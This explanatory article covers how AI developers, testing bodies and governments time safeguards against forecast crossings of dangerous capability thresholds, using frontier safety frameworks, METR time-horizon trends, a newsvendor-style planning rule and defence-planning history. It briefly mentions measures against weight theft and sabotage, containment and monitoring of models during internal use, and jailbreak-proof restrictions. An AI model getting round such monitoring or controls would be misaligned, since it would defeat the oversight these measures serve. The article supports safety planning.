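# Planning AI safeguards and policy around forecasts of dangerous capability thresholds

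## What does it mean to plan safeguards around a predicted crossing?

Planning safeguards around a predicted crossing means preparing protection against a dangerous AI capability before any model has it, on a timetable based on a forecast. AI developers, the institutes that test their models, legislators, and health and security agencies plan this way because good protection can take months or years to build, and a more capable model may arrive sooner.

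Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives an example in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for its own protective work. The company thinks it plausible "as soon as early 2027" that its systems could fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields such as energy, weapons development and AI itself. It lists protections it expects to have finished by then, including a system that investigates misuse with little or no human involvement, and central records of AI development that the company can search, with AI, for signs of theft or sabotage. In the October 2026 version, these two have a target date of January 1, 2027. Anthropic treats early 2027 as the point from which the possibility is serious enough that the protections should be in place, but it does not claim that automated research will probably arrive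 then.

### Thresholds, dates and safeguards

A *capability threshold* is a level of AI ability, fixed in advance, that calls for stronger safeguards. A *safeguard* is any measure that lowers the risk from a capable model, such as a filter on its outputs, a limit on who may use it, or protection of its *model weights*. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it, including by training away its refusals.

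The *crossing date* is the date on which the first model reaches a capability threshold. Nobody knows this date in advance, so planners have to work with a probability distribution over possible dates. *Lead time* is the time from deciding to prepare a measure until it works in practice, including hiring, building, testing and repair.

Developers write their capability thresholds into a *frontier safety framework*, a published policy that links those thresholds to safeguards and decisions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine contained capability thresholds, and all twelve described measures against misuse of a released model.

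Three risk areas come up most often. A model could help people without expert training make and use biological or chemical weapons. It could automate or strengthen cyberattacks, for instance on the systems that run critical infrastructure. It could also automate AI research, which would make every other capability, including the dangerous ones, arrive sooner.

The frameworks set different thresholds. According to METR's comparison, OpenAI's biology threshold covers models that give novices meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's at the time covered models that significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. A model could cross one threshold but not the other, so a forecast of a crossing date is of little use unless it specifies the threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes common thresholds for cyberattack, biology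 and automated research. The proposal is simplest for automated research, where it tracks increases in the rate of AI progress, much like the companies' own thresholds. It is least complete for biology, where data are scarce and nobody has yet collected the necessary expert estimates of *uplift*, the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task that comes from using an AI system.

### Why a test can come too late

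Forecasts give developers time to build safeguards before a model crosses a dangerous threshold. It would be simpler to test every model and strengthen the safeguards only when a test shows that a threshold has been crossed, but the new safeguards could then come too late. Suppose a safeguard takes twelve months to build and the developer finishes a stronger model every four months. If work begins on the day of the positive test, the developer will have three stronger models by the time the safeguard works.

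Tests also take time, and their results may be inconclusive. Anthropic (2026), explaining version 3.0 of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model is low, but passing those tests does not establish that the risk is high. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out more, but the results remained ambiguous, partly because more powerful models appear before such studies finish. Meanwhile, the company applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. This is a developer's account of its own conduct, but there is some reason to believe it because it counts against a policy the developer had promoted since 2023.

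Automated research is even harder to catch in time, because the evidence consists largely of trends in existing models. One way to meet Anthropic's threshold for it is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, to two years' worth in one, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling. The newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of Anthropic's share prospectus. In October 2026 the company warned investors that it might notice a significant acceleration only after the fact. A week later it added that this had already happened. On November 10 it announced that it had met the threshold, basing that judgement on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on observations of current models.

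In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, which had access to non-public data, agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated an acceleration by a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures, against a threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations nonetheless leaned towards thinking that the models had not yet crossed it. Nearly four months after mid-July, specialists with access to the data could still give only a probability. Anthropic's November judgement is harder to check, because the company has not said publicly which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

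### From forecast to spread

In the sequence planners have in mind, they first forecast the crossing date, then start work on a safeguard early enough to cover its lead time. Later, a warning test raises an alarm. Developers usually set this alarm below the level they consider dangerous, and the margin between the two is the *safety buffer*. A model then crosses the threshold, quite possibly inside a company and without anyone else knowing, and is later released to customers.

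The spread of the capability to *open-weight models*, whose weights anyone can download, comes last. A developer cannot recall such a model or enforce safeguards on the copies. Capabilities tend to become cheaper to reproduce, so one developer's careful release has little effect on what will be available elsewhere later.

Events may not follow this order. Work may start after the crossing, a test may miss it, and a thief may spread the weights before any release. But the sequence shows why safeguards have different deadlines. Protection against theft has to work as soon as the weights are worth stealing, which is at the crossing or earlier. A filter against misuse by customers has to work by release. Defences outside the model, such as controls on the sale of synthetic DNA, have to work by the time the capability spreads, and from then on they have to provide most of the protection.

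OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in 2026 followed the middle steps of this sequence. The company first judged that Astra might reach the level of cyber capability that its framework labels Critical, and ran further evaluations. In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, OpenAI announced that the model met the threshold because, given suitable tools and access, it can find new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards at this level even during development. Astra's safeguards were therefore due by the time it crossed the threshold, and a plan that counted back from the release date would have started too late.

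### Prepare, act on a test, or hold back

A planner can prepare for a threshold based on a forecast, act when a test triggers, or hold the model back until the safeguards exist.

People who plan safeguards around a forecast accept that they may be wrong about the date. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare them with defence planners, who develop responses to plausible and grave contingencies without first agreeing on how probable each is. Language models did most of the drafting of this RAND report, under human direction and review. The comparison supports having plans ready, but it does not justify paying for every measure at once. Sarma and colleagues want planners to watch for concrete signs that they should revise their assumptions, such as AI systems completing multiweek software projects on their own.

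The idea behind *if-then commitments* is to act when a test triggers. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank on international affairs, gives the general form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay development or release if necessary to ensure this. Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 and is married to Anthropic's president, so he is arguing for it as an insider, though he is frank about its limits.

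Karnofsky's worked example concerns weapons. The "if" is a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give that person a substantial chance, for instance above 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. The "then" is that the developer may release the model only in ways that reliably prevent even a determined user from extracting such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. Karnofsky calls the capability in the "if" a tripwire. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), a later paper of his, proposes six tripwires that could deserve advance preparation.

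The scheme is attractive because people who disagree about when the capability will arrive can still agree to it. Those who expect it soon will expect safeguards soon, while those who think it will never arrive will expect little more than the cost of running tests. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes the tests as tripwires rather than forecasts, since they settle who acts and how without requiring anyone to predict when.

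This is right about the trigger, but the safeguards promised in the "then" take time to build. If a developer has promised jailbreak-proof restrictions (restrictions that no wording of a request can get round) and has not begun work on them when the test comes back positive, it can only stop or break the promise. Karnofsky recognises this, and says one benefit of a commitment is that it lets a company build a roadmap. If the company expects the capability in N years, it can staff its teams to have the safeguards ready by then. N is a forecast, and the width of the safety buffer also depends on a forecast of how far capability is likely to climb while the remaining work gets done. Developers also have to guess what future models will be able to do when they choose which capabilities to write into the "if".

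Holding the model back is the only response that can still work when the forecast is wrong, provided that somebody notices the model has crossed the threshold. METR found conditions for halting release in nine of the twelve frameworks, and conditions for halting development in eight. But a hold costs revenue and does not bind rivals that have made no such promise. It also leaves some risk, because the weights exist and the company's own staff and systems may be using the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, therefore covers containment during research and monitoring during internal use before misuse by the public. A hold may also have no foreseeable end. Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that some of the strongest safeguards in its earlier policy might be impossible without collective action, and cited RAND's assessment that the highest standard of weight security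 is "currently not possible".

The three responses therefore work best together. The forecast determines when work on the safeguards starts, the test determines when the obligation falls due, and the hold applies if the work isn't finished by then.

### Who has to choose a date

Developers must decide when to move staff and money onto a safeguard, and later whether to release a finished model. Testing bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, must have a test ready before any model can pass it. They must also decide when to warn governments, even though the evidence is incomplete.

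Legislators choose when to draft a rule and when to bring it into force. A law that comes too early may lock in tests and safeguards that later prove poor. In 2024 Karnofsky thought it too soon to prescribe specific commitments, and imagined practices mature enough for regulation in perhaps two years. By February 2026, according to Anthropic, California, New York and the European Union had begun to require published frameworks, while efforts on safety had made little progress at the US federal level.

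Health and security agencies have to decide when to make purchases, train staff and assign legal powers. Mengesha and colleagues found that the UK's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, so work on a defence that takes three years to build may start too late. In a pilot study, they also rated government capabilities, such as containing a model that is already in use, against a range of AI crises. In the vast majority of cases, they judged that a government could not use the capability in time unless it had prepared it beforehand. The evidence is thin, since the team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and is not strongly committed to the results.

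These planners may need to start at different times even if they share a forecast. To be ready for a crossing in early 2027, a company that needed six months to build a filter could have started in mid-2026, while an agency that needed three years for its part should have started in early 2024.

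## How does a forecast become a date to start work?

A forecast gives a range of dates, so a planner has to choose one to be ready by before subtracting a lead time from a date like "early 2027". A planner who aims for the median accepts an even chance of finishing late. That may be reasonable if a late safeguard does no more damage than an early one, or reckless if it does much more.

### The planning rule

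Deciding when to start work on safeguards is a version of the *newsvendor problem*, which has a standard solution in operations research, the mathematics of planning things like stock levels and timetables. A newspaper seller buys papers in the morning without knowing how many customers will come. The seller loses money on unsold papers and misses sales by running out, so if lost sales cost more than leftovers, the seller should buy more papers than an ordinary day requires. The safeguard planner chooses how many months ahead to start instead of how many papers to buy.

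Let *T* be the crossing date and *F*(*t*) the probability that the crossing happens by date *t*. The planner chooses *r*, the date on which the safeguard is ready. Every month of readiness before the crossing costs *e*: the safeguard needs upkeep, it may block harmless requests, and the people who built it could have done something else first. Every month after the crossing without the safeguard costs *l*, in risk to the public or, if the developer holds the model back, in lost revenue. The expected cost is then

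*C*(*r*) = *e* × (expected months early) + *l* × (expected months late).

To find the lowest point, suppose the planner considers putting readiness off by one more month. With probability *F*(*r*) the crossing has already happened, so the safeguard is already late and the extra month costs *l*. With probability 1 − *F*(*r*) the crossing is still to come, the safeguard would have stood idle, and the delay saves *e*. Early on, *F*(*r*) is close to zero and putting things off pays. It stops paying when the expected loss has grown as large as the expected saving:

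*l* × *F*(*r*) = *e* × (1 − *F*(*r*)), which gives *F*(*r*) = *e* / (*e* + *l*).

The fraction on the right is the *planning quantile*, the percentile of the forecast crossing date by which the planner wants the safeguard ready. It depends only on how many times worse a month of exposure to biological attack is than a month of idle protection, so the planner doesn't have to estimate the absolute harm of either. A planner who uses the 10th percentile can also ignore disagreement about the far end of the forecast, such as whether the 90th percentile is five years away or fifty.

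If the lead time *L* is known, work should start at *r* − *L*. (Mosca's inequality, a rule for replacing encryption in time, is a similar calculation with single figures instead of distributions.) If *L* is also uncertain, work that starts on date *s* finishes late whenever *s* + *L* falls after *T*, or equivalently, whenever *s* falls after *T* − *L*, the last start date that would have been in time. The same derivation applies with *T* − *L* in place of *T*, so the planner starts at the same quantile of *T* − *L*.

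### A worked example

Suppose a forecast puts the 10th, 25th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the crossing date at 9, 14, 24 and 64 months from now, and the safeguard takes 12 months to build.

| Cost of a late month, compared with an early one | Planning quantile | Ready by | Start work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 50th percentile | Month 24 | Month 12 |
| Three times as high | 25th percentile | Month 14 | Month 2 |
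| Nine times as high | 10th percentile | Month 9 | Three months ago |

Three planners who agree on the forecast and the lead time can therefore start work 15 months apart without any of them making a mistake. Even planners at the same company can differ, because a developer's finance department, which counts lost sales, will arrive at a smaller *l* than its safety team, which counts harm to outsiders.

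Uncertainty about the lead time matters most to the planner who most fears being late. If the safeguard is equally likely to take 6 or 18 months, regardless of the crossing date, the average is still 12 months. But with linear interpolation between the percentiles, the planner in the bottom row should have started nearly six months ago instead of three. For a planner who considers being early and being late equally bad, the same uncertainty moves the start slightly later, to about month 15, because this forecast has a long tail of late dates. Subtracting an average lead time from a percentile of the crossing date can therefore give a start date that is too early or too late.

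The planner whose start date has already passed should begin today. The safeguard will then be ready in month 12, when the chance that the threshold has already been crossed is about 19 percent instead of the intended 10. Extra staff or bought-in components may shorten the work, but on these figures finishing sooner helps surprisingly little. Cutting the first month from the schedule saves about three quarters of the cost of having a finished safeguard sit unused for a month, and cutting the third saves almost nothing, because expected cost changes slowly near its minimum. It may be better to start with a cruder safeguard that can be working by month 9, such as restricting the model to vetted customers. A developer can also decide now to hold the model back if the threshold is crossed before the safeguard is ready. A public agency usually has no model to hold back, so it has to focus on limiting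 the damage.

A low planning quantile often means preparing for something that will probably not happen by the planned date. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted developments during 2025. One question was whether OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high that year. The median forecast was 30 percent, and the rating did rise. A planner using this forecast and aiming for the median date would not have been ready by the end of the year. A planner who considered being late three times as bad as being early would have been ready, because the 25th percentile date fell before then. One event can't show that the rule is right, and in most years when forecasters give 30 percent, the cautious planner will have paid for a safeguard that isn't yet needed.

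### How sensitive is the date to the trend?

For capabilities that depend on long stretches of independent work, planners often base their dates on METR's measurements of the *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent, where length is the time a skilled human would need. In January 2026, METR published a new version of these measurements based on 228 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity (METR 2026). The horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024.

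The leading model in that release, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of 320 minutes. Suppose a planner sets a threshold at 16 times this, about 85 hours or two working weeks. The threshold is then four doublings away.

| Doubling time | Period of the fit | Four doublings | Start, with a lead time of 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Since 2024 | About 12 months | Now |
| 131 days | Since 2023 | About 17 months | Month 5 |
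| 196 days | Since 2019 | About 26 months | Month 14 |

Changing the trend line's first year can move the crossing by 14 months, which is longer than the whole lead time. Each row also has its own error. METR's 95 percent interval for the middle rate runs from 107 to 161 days, which puts the crossing 14 to 21 months away, and METR gives no interval for the fastest rate. The rows are not percentiles, so a planner has to decide how likely each one is. Someone who gives each rate a one-third chance, and who thinks being late is more than twice as bad as being early, should plan on 12 months.

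The starting level is uncertain too. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. With the doubling time fixed at 131 days and the threshold at 85 hours, the low end gives a crossing in 21 months and the high end in 12. In March METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its statistical model had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. A 20 percent fall adds about six weeks to the wait. Because the correction changed the horizons of older models less, the January doubling times are also probably somewhat too short. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public would have cut the horizon of the next leader, Claude Opus 4.6, from about 12 hours to just over 7.

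The rate appears to be a more reliable input than the level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in how long humans take to do each task. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that large would not change the forecast date for a threshold of "16 times the present level", but it would move the date for a threshold of "85 hours" by more than one doubling time. Planners who can choose how to define a threshold should therefore know whether theirs is relative to the present level or a fixed number of hours.

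Each doubling may also not be an equal step. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR fitted its faster trends to the years when models were passing through this easier range, so part of the recent speed may not carry over to longer tasks.

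Forecasters often predict the capability level at a given date rather than the date a given level will be reached, but converting one to the other is simple. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* reports an earlier forecast of the best time horizon at the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours, a median of 24 and an 80th percentile of 40. This implies a 20 percent chance of crossing a 40-hour threshold by the end of that year and an 80 percent chance of crossing a 15-hour threshold. Forecasts for other dates fill in the rest of *F*. The forecast soon looked too low, because Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours.

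### When the measure runs out

By then METR's tasks were becoming too easy to measure the time horizons of frontier models. In its progress report for February, METR (2026) described the enlarged set as "nearly saturated", and on May 8 it added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. No task in the set was longer than 30 hours. A planner who, in the spring of 2026, set a threshold at sixteen times the horizon of Opus 4.6, or about 190 hours, could extrapolate when models would cross it but had no way to observe the crossing.

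METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its measurements, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but METR's staff did not find a single useful test among those that models designed for them. If a threshold requires the kind of judgement needed to design such tests, a forecast based on the trend in coding tasks may put the date much too early.

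The same doubt applies to ordinary work inside an AI company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 percent. The agents were still failing more than half of these tasks months after METR had measured horizons of 12 hours or more. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such data as proof that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. His criticism is fair where a threshold concerns messy real work, but it has less force where the dangerous task is self-contained and easy to check, as breaking into a computer system often is.

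Time horizons also differ by subject. METR (2026), a note on their limitations, puts horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, a gap of five to seven doublings. If each doubling takes 131 days, a threshold that depends on visual computer use would be reached roughly two years later than one that depends on software.

If AI is speeding up AI research, a forecast that assumes a constant rate of progress would put the threshold date too late. METR's November report put Anthropic's recent progress at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If progress towards a threshold 24 months away sped up by the same factor, the threshold would be crossed in about 13 months, or in less than 9 at the top of the interval. The lead time for safeguards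 would not shrink to match unless AI also sped up building them.

### Costs that do not grow month by month

The planning rule assumes that two months of lateness do twice as much harm as one. But a single theft of model weights on the first unprotected day can do all the damage. If any lateness, however short, brings the same expected loss *K*, the planner should be ready once the monthly chance of a crossing, given that none has happened yet, reaches *e* / *K*. In the worked example, the safeguard should be ready in month 9 if the loss equals 50 months of idle readiness, and today if it equals 100 months.

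Each month without a safeguard may do more harm than the last as more people learn how to misuse a model, or less once a rival has released the same capability without protection. A safeguard built far in advance may suit the wrong kind of model, and the planner would then have to build it again.

The rule is harder to apply when the harm would be irreversible and very large. If starting late is 99 times as bad as starting early, the planning quantile is the first percentile, which nobody can estimate with much confidence for an AI forecast. As *l* grows without limit, the rule reduces to starting everything immediately. That doesn't help a planner with a fixed budget and ten possible safeguards, who has to compare how much harm each one prevents per month of work.

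### The value of waiting

The rule also treats the start date as a single decision, though a planner can wait for more information before committing. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that people who expect to learn more should place extra value on choices that keep their options open. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later developed the idea for business investment, arguing that a firm that cannot recover the cost of a factory should count the right to postpone building it as an asset, much like a financial option.

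For safeguards, the argument supports both waiting and starting early, because money spent on building is hard to recover and so are model weights once they have spread. Suppose a model will cross the threshold in either month 12 or month 48, with equal probability, and the safeguard takes 12 months to build. Each month the safeguard is late again counts as nine units of loss, and each month it is early counts as one. An evaluation due in three months will show which date is right.

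Starting now risks 36 idle months, an expected loss of 18 units. Waiting for the result risks three late months at 9 units each, an expected loss of 13.5, so waiting is better. If the evaluation were five months away, the expected loss from waiting would be 22.5 and the planner should start at once. The planner could also start now and stop in month 3 if the result is good. The expected loss is then half the value of the abandoned work, so this option beats waiting unless that work is worth more than 27 units. Design, hiring and other cheap early stages should therefore start well before the planner is willing to pay for the whole project.

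This calculation overstates the value of waiting, because real evaluations seldom settle the date. New evidence can also arrive too late to act on. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi quotes the forecaster Eli Lifland, whose median date for an AI that surpasses human AI researchers moved from about 2030 to 2027, largely because of METR's November report. A planner who followed his median and needed two years of lead time would have planned to start in 2028, then learned in November 2026 that the right year was 2025. thezvi concludes that a plan should work whether or not the threshold is crossed in 2027.

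### A date that the developer can move

Unlike the newsvendor, who cannot influence demand, a developer can slow its own training or keep a finished model off the market, which can lower *l*. If an unprotected month is nine times as bad as an early one, but holding the model back is only three times as bad, a developer that is certain to hold should set *l* to three. Its planning quantile then rises from the 10th to the 25th percentile, and in the worked example it can start in month 2. This gains five months, but only if the developer notices when the threshold is crossed and keeps its commitment to hold while competitors carry on. If either is doubtful, it should use a value nearer nine.

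Outsiders have to guess what developers will do. The forecasts that thezvi reports assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, yet in 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for one. The Indian Express lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI among his supporters, and President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang among his opponents. Suppose a planner sees a 30 percent chance of a slowdown that would delay the crossing by two years. In the worked example, this moves the median from month 24 to about month 37, but the 10th percentile only from month 9 to month 10. An agency that considers starting late and starting early equally bad could reasonably put off its work for about a year. One that considers starting late nine times as bad could wait only about a month longer, and is still behind schedule.

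## What happened when defence, flood and encryption planners worked from forecasts?

Defence ministries have worked from forecasts for more than a century, planning years ahead against rivals who hide what they are building. Their record is mixed, though Sarma and colleagues present defence planners as a model for AI. Some of the planners' worst decisions followed forecasts that turned out to be right.

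### Britain's Ten Year Rule

In August 1919 the British government told its armed forces to draw up their budgets on the assumption that the empire would fight no great war for ten years. According to the record of parliamentary debates (Hansard, 1919), Prime Minister David Lloyd George cited the Duke of Wellington, who had advised after the Napoleonic Wars that Britain did not need to fear any enemy for a generation. After Wellington's advice, Britain fought no big European war for forty years.

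One precedent is thin evidence, but Britain's forecast of ten years of peace was correct on every day from August 1919 until September 1929, because its next war with a great power began in September 1939. The problem was how ministers renewed the forecast. In July 1928, as the Cabinet's *The Basis of Service Estimates* records, the Committee of Imperial Defence recommended assuming that "at any given date there will be no major war for ten years", which restarted the ten years each day. If rearmament takes five years, a planner who expects ten years of peace should start in five years' time, and will reach the same conclusion every day after that.

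The committee was to review the assumption every year, and any department that came to doubt it had a duty to ask for an earlier review. But nobody wrote down which events would justify a change. In the German election of autumn 1930, extremist parties won nearly a third of the votes, and the following spring the head of the army warned the committee that a bloc of powers hostile to the peace settlement was emerging. *Disarmament and Rearmament*, a chapter of the British official history of the war, reports that the committee nevertheless reaffirmed the rule in June 1931. The Prime Minister, Ramsay MacDonald, had wanted to abolish the rule, but his Foreign Secretary persuaded the committee to keep it. War began 21 months before the ten years counted from that reaffirmation were up.

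Defence spending fell from £189 million in 1921–22 to £102 million in 1932. The rule was only one cause, and the historian John Ferris has shown that it did little to shape the services' plans before 1924. By the early 1930s the forces were in a poor state. The army could mobilise one infantry division and one cavalry brigade in less than three weeks, compared with six infantry divisions and a cavalry division in 1914. A modern cruiser could outrange the guns of every port in the empire.

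Japan attacked Shanghai early in 1932, and the British Cabinet cancelled the rule in March. The Second World War was still seven and a half years away, but the cancellation led to very little work at first. Ministers were fighting an economic depression and warned the armed services that the decision did not justify higher spending. They were also negotiating at Geneva for general disarmament, and argued that it would be wrong to rearm during the talks. They did not appoint a committee to list the worst deficiencies until November 1933, when they could see that the talks would fail.

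That committee had an excellent forecast. The army's General Staff believed that Germany might be ready for war by 1938 or 1939. The committee proposed to spend about £71 million over five years, which would have finished the work just in time. Ministers cut the total by about a third and the army's share by about half, and relied on a larger air force to deter Germany. *Disarmament and Rearmament* points out that this air force had few reserves, so an enemy who counted British aircraft factories might have worked out that the force could not fight for long.

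Scheme F, in February 1936, was the first programme designed to fight a war in the air rather than to impress people, and by then more than half of the warning time had gone. It called for over 8,000 new aircraft in three years. After two years the factories had delivered 4,500, according to *Early Replacement, 1934-1938*, a chapter of the official history of war production. About 3,000 of those came from older orders and were not of the most advanced types. The Air Ministry had also sized the scheme to match what it knew of German plans at the start of 1936, but Germany kept enlarging them. Yearly spending on equipment for the three services rose from £37 million in 1933–34 to £273 million in 1938–39, but the government did not begin to plan for a land war in Europe until the spring of 1939.

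Some of the delay was useful. In 1934 and 1935 the Air Staff did not want to fill its squadrons with aircraft that would soon be obsolete, because the Spitfire and other modern types were still in development. In 1932, no one could have bought a good way to detect approaching bombers either. Engineers had tried concrete "acoustic mirrors" up to two hundred feet long, with disappointing results, and the solution came a few years later. But new designs were no reason to put off everything else, since Britain would need pilots and airfields whichever aircraft it chose. The National Archives' *Extract from a review dated 1935 covering defence policy, 1923-1935* (1935) quotes the air minister's warning to the Cabinet in February 1934 that training people, acquiring land for airfields and putting up buildings would all take some years.

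The forecasters predicted the date of the war better than its course. In *Grand Strategy*, another of the official histories, Gibbs found that the pre-war plans anticipated the first months in north-western Europe fairly well but bore no relation to Germany's conquest of the rest of Western Europe or Japan's advance across South-east Asia. Forces built early for a particular enemy can be the wrong ones. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *A Ten-Year Rule for Defense Planning* (July 2001) used this argument to reopen the question for the United States, and suggested that US forces were ready for enemies unlike those of the future. The attacks that September supported the point about unfamiliar enemies, but they also showed how little a government can rely on an assumption of peaceful years.

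An AI agency would repeat the mistake of 1928 if it assumed every year that no dangerous model would appear in the next three. The two-year limit in the UK's National Security Risk Assessment comes close to this, because a threat that is always forecast to be three years away never enters the plan. An assumption that ends on a fixed calendar date, with a list of observations that would cancel it sooner, avoids the problem. Ministers waiting for an international slowdown in AI are in a similar position to those who waited for Geneva, because they will have lost the time they spent waiting if the talks fail.

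The comparison is weaker on speed and visibility. Germany needed factories, airfields and trained crews, and British ministers could roughly estimate its air strength. In November 1934 they put it at between 600 and 1,000 military aircraft of all types, and German records later showed 565 suitable for front-line units, many missing engines or other parts. A company can train a dangerous model within months, in a data centre it already uses for ordinary work, so governments that abandon an overoptimistic forecast about AI are unlikely to have seven years left.

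### The missile gap

American planners in the late 1950s made the opposite error and overestimated the Soviet missile force. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a warhead between continents. In August 1958 US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 such missiles in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. The US Air Force's figures were higher than the CIA's, but both were far above the true number. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign.

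By September 1961, after a year of photographs from the first American spy satellites, the agencies had lowered their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The real number appears to have been about four. The analysts had forecast what Soviet industry could build, but Soviet leaders had chosen to build only a few of their clumsy first missiles and wait for a better one.

The new evidence did not stop the American build-up. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap. The next month Kennedy asked Congress for more missile submarines and twice the production capacity for Minuteman, a land-based missile. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles. A planner who starts early may find it hard to stop when good news arrives, because by then the programme may have contractors, supporters and campaign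 promises behind it.

Planners should still be cautious, but the planning quantile already allows for the harm of being late, so forecasters shouldn't add caution of their own. Suppose an honest forecast puts the 10th percentile of the crossing date at 9 months and the median at 24. If the forecasters report 9 months as their median to be safe, a planner who then takes the 10th percentile of that forecast may aim for month 3, which counts caution twice. Forecasters should therefore give their honest distribution and leave the allowance for harm to the people who will bear it.

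In *Are you really in a race?* (2022), Haydn Belfield, who studies existential risk, warns that AI developers may be just as mistaken about their rivals as earlier weapons planners and scientists were. Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear war planner at RAND, believed in the missile gap until he saw the secret estimates, and physicists built an atomic bomb to beat a German project that had already stalled. The warning bears most on decisions to go faster. Preparing a filter against weapons advice too early wastes some money and annoys some customers, but it gives no rival a reason to speed up. If a company trains a stronger model sooner because it overestimates a competitor, everyone has less time before a dangerous capability threshold is crossed.

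Satellites settled the missile question because launch sites are large and fixed. Satellites can find data centres too, but a photograph of one does not show what the model inside can do. To judge a rival's AI capabilities, governments may have to rely on released models, leaks and spies, so a false alarm could last longer than the missile gap scare did.

### Missile defence and the "3+3" plan

In the 1990s American planners tried to avoid choosing a date. A National Intelligence Estimate of November 1995, the joint view of the US intelligence agencies, concluded that over the next 15 years no country beyond the declared nuclear powers would acquire a missile able to reach the 48 contiguous states or Canada. Critics complained that this left out Alaska and Hawaii. A panel led by Robert Gates, a former CIA director, agreed and thought the work hasty, but it found no sign that politicians had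 influenced the analysts.

The Defense Department responded in 1996 with a plan called "3+3". Engineers would spend three years developing a national missile defence. If a threat had appeared by then, the department would deploy the system within three more years. Otherwise, the engineers would keep improving the design, and the department would remain able to deploy it within three years. This approach means paying for the early stages of a safeguard and postponing the expensive ones until there is better evidence.

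The plan required engineers to finish development in three years and the United States to receive at least three years' warning of a missile threat. Both soon looked doubtful. In February 1998 a panel of experts under Larry Welch, a retired Air Force general, described the hurried testing in missile defence programmes as a "rush to failure". In July a commission that Congress had set up under Donald Rumsfeld reported unanimously that countries such as North Korea and Iran could threaten the United States with missiles within about five years of deciding to do so. It added that the United States might not know about the decision for several of those years. If the United States found out three years after the decision, it would have about two years' warning, but the defence would take three years to deploy.

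On August 31, less than seven weeks later, North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan. It failed to put a satellite into orbit, but the third stage surprised American analysts. In January 1999 the Defense Department announced more money for deployment and moved the target date from 2003 to 2005 because the technology was not ready. President Clinton left the decision to his successor, and in 2002 President Bush ordered the department to begin deployment. The first interceptor went into its silo in Alaska in July 2004.

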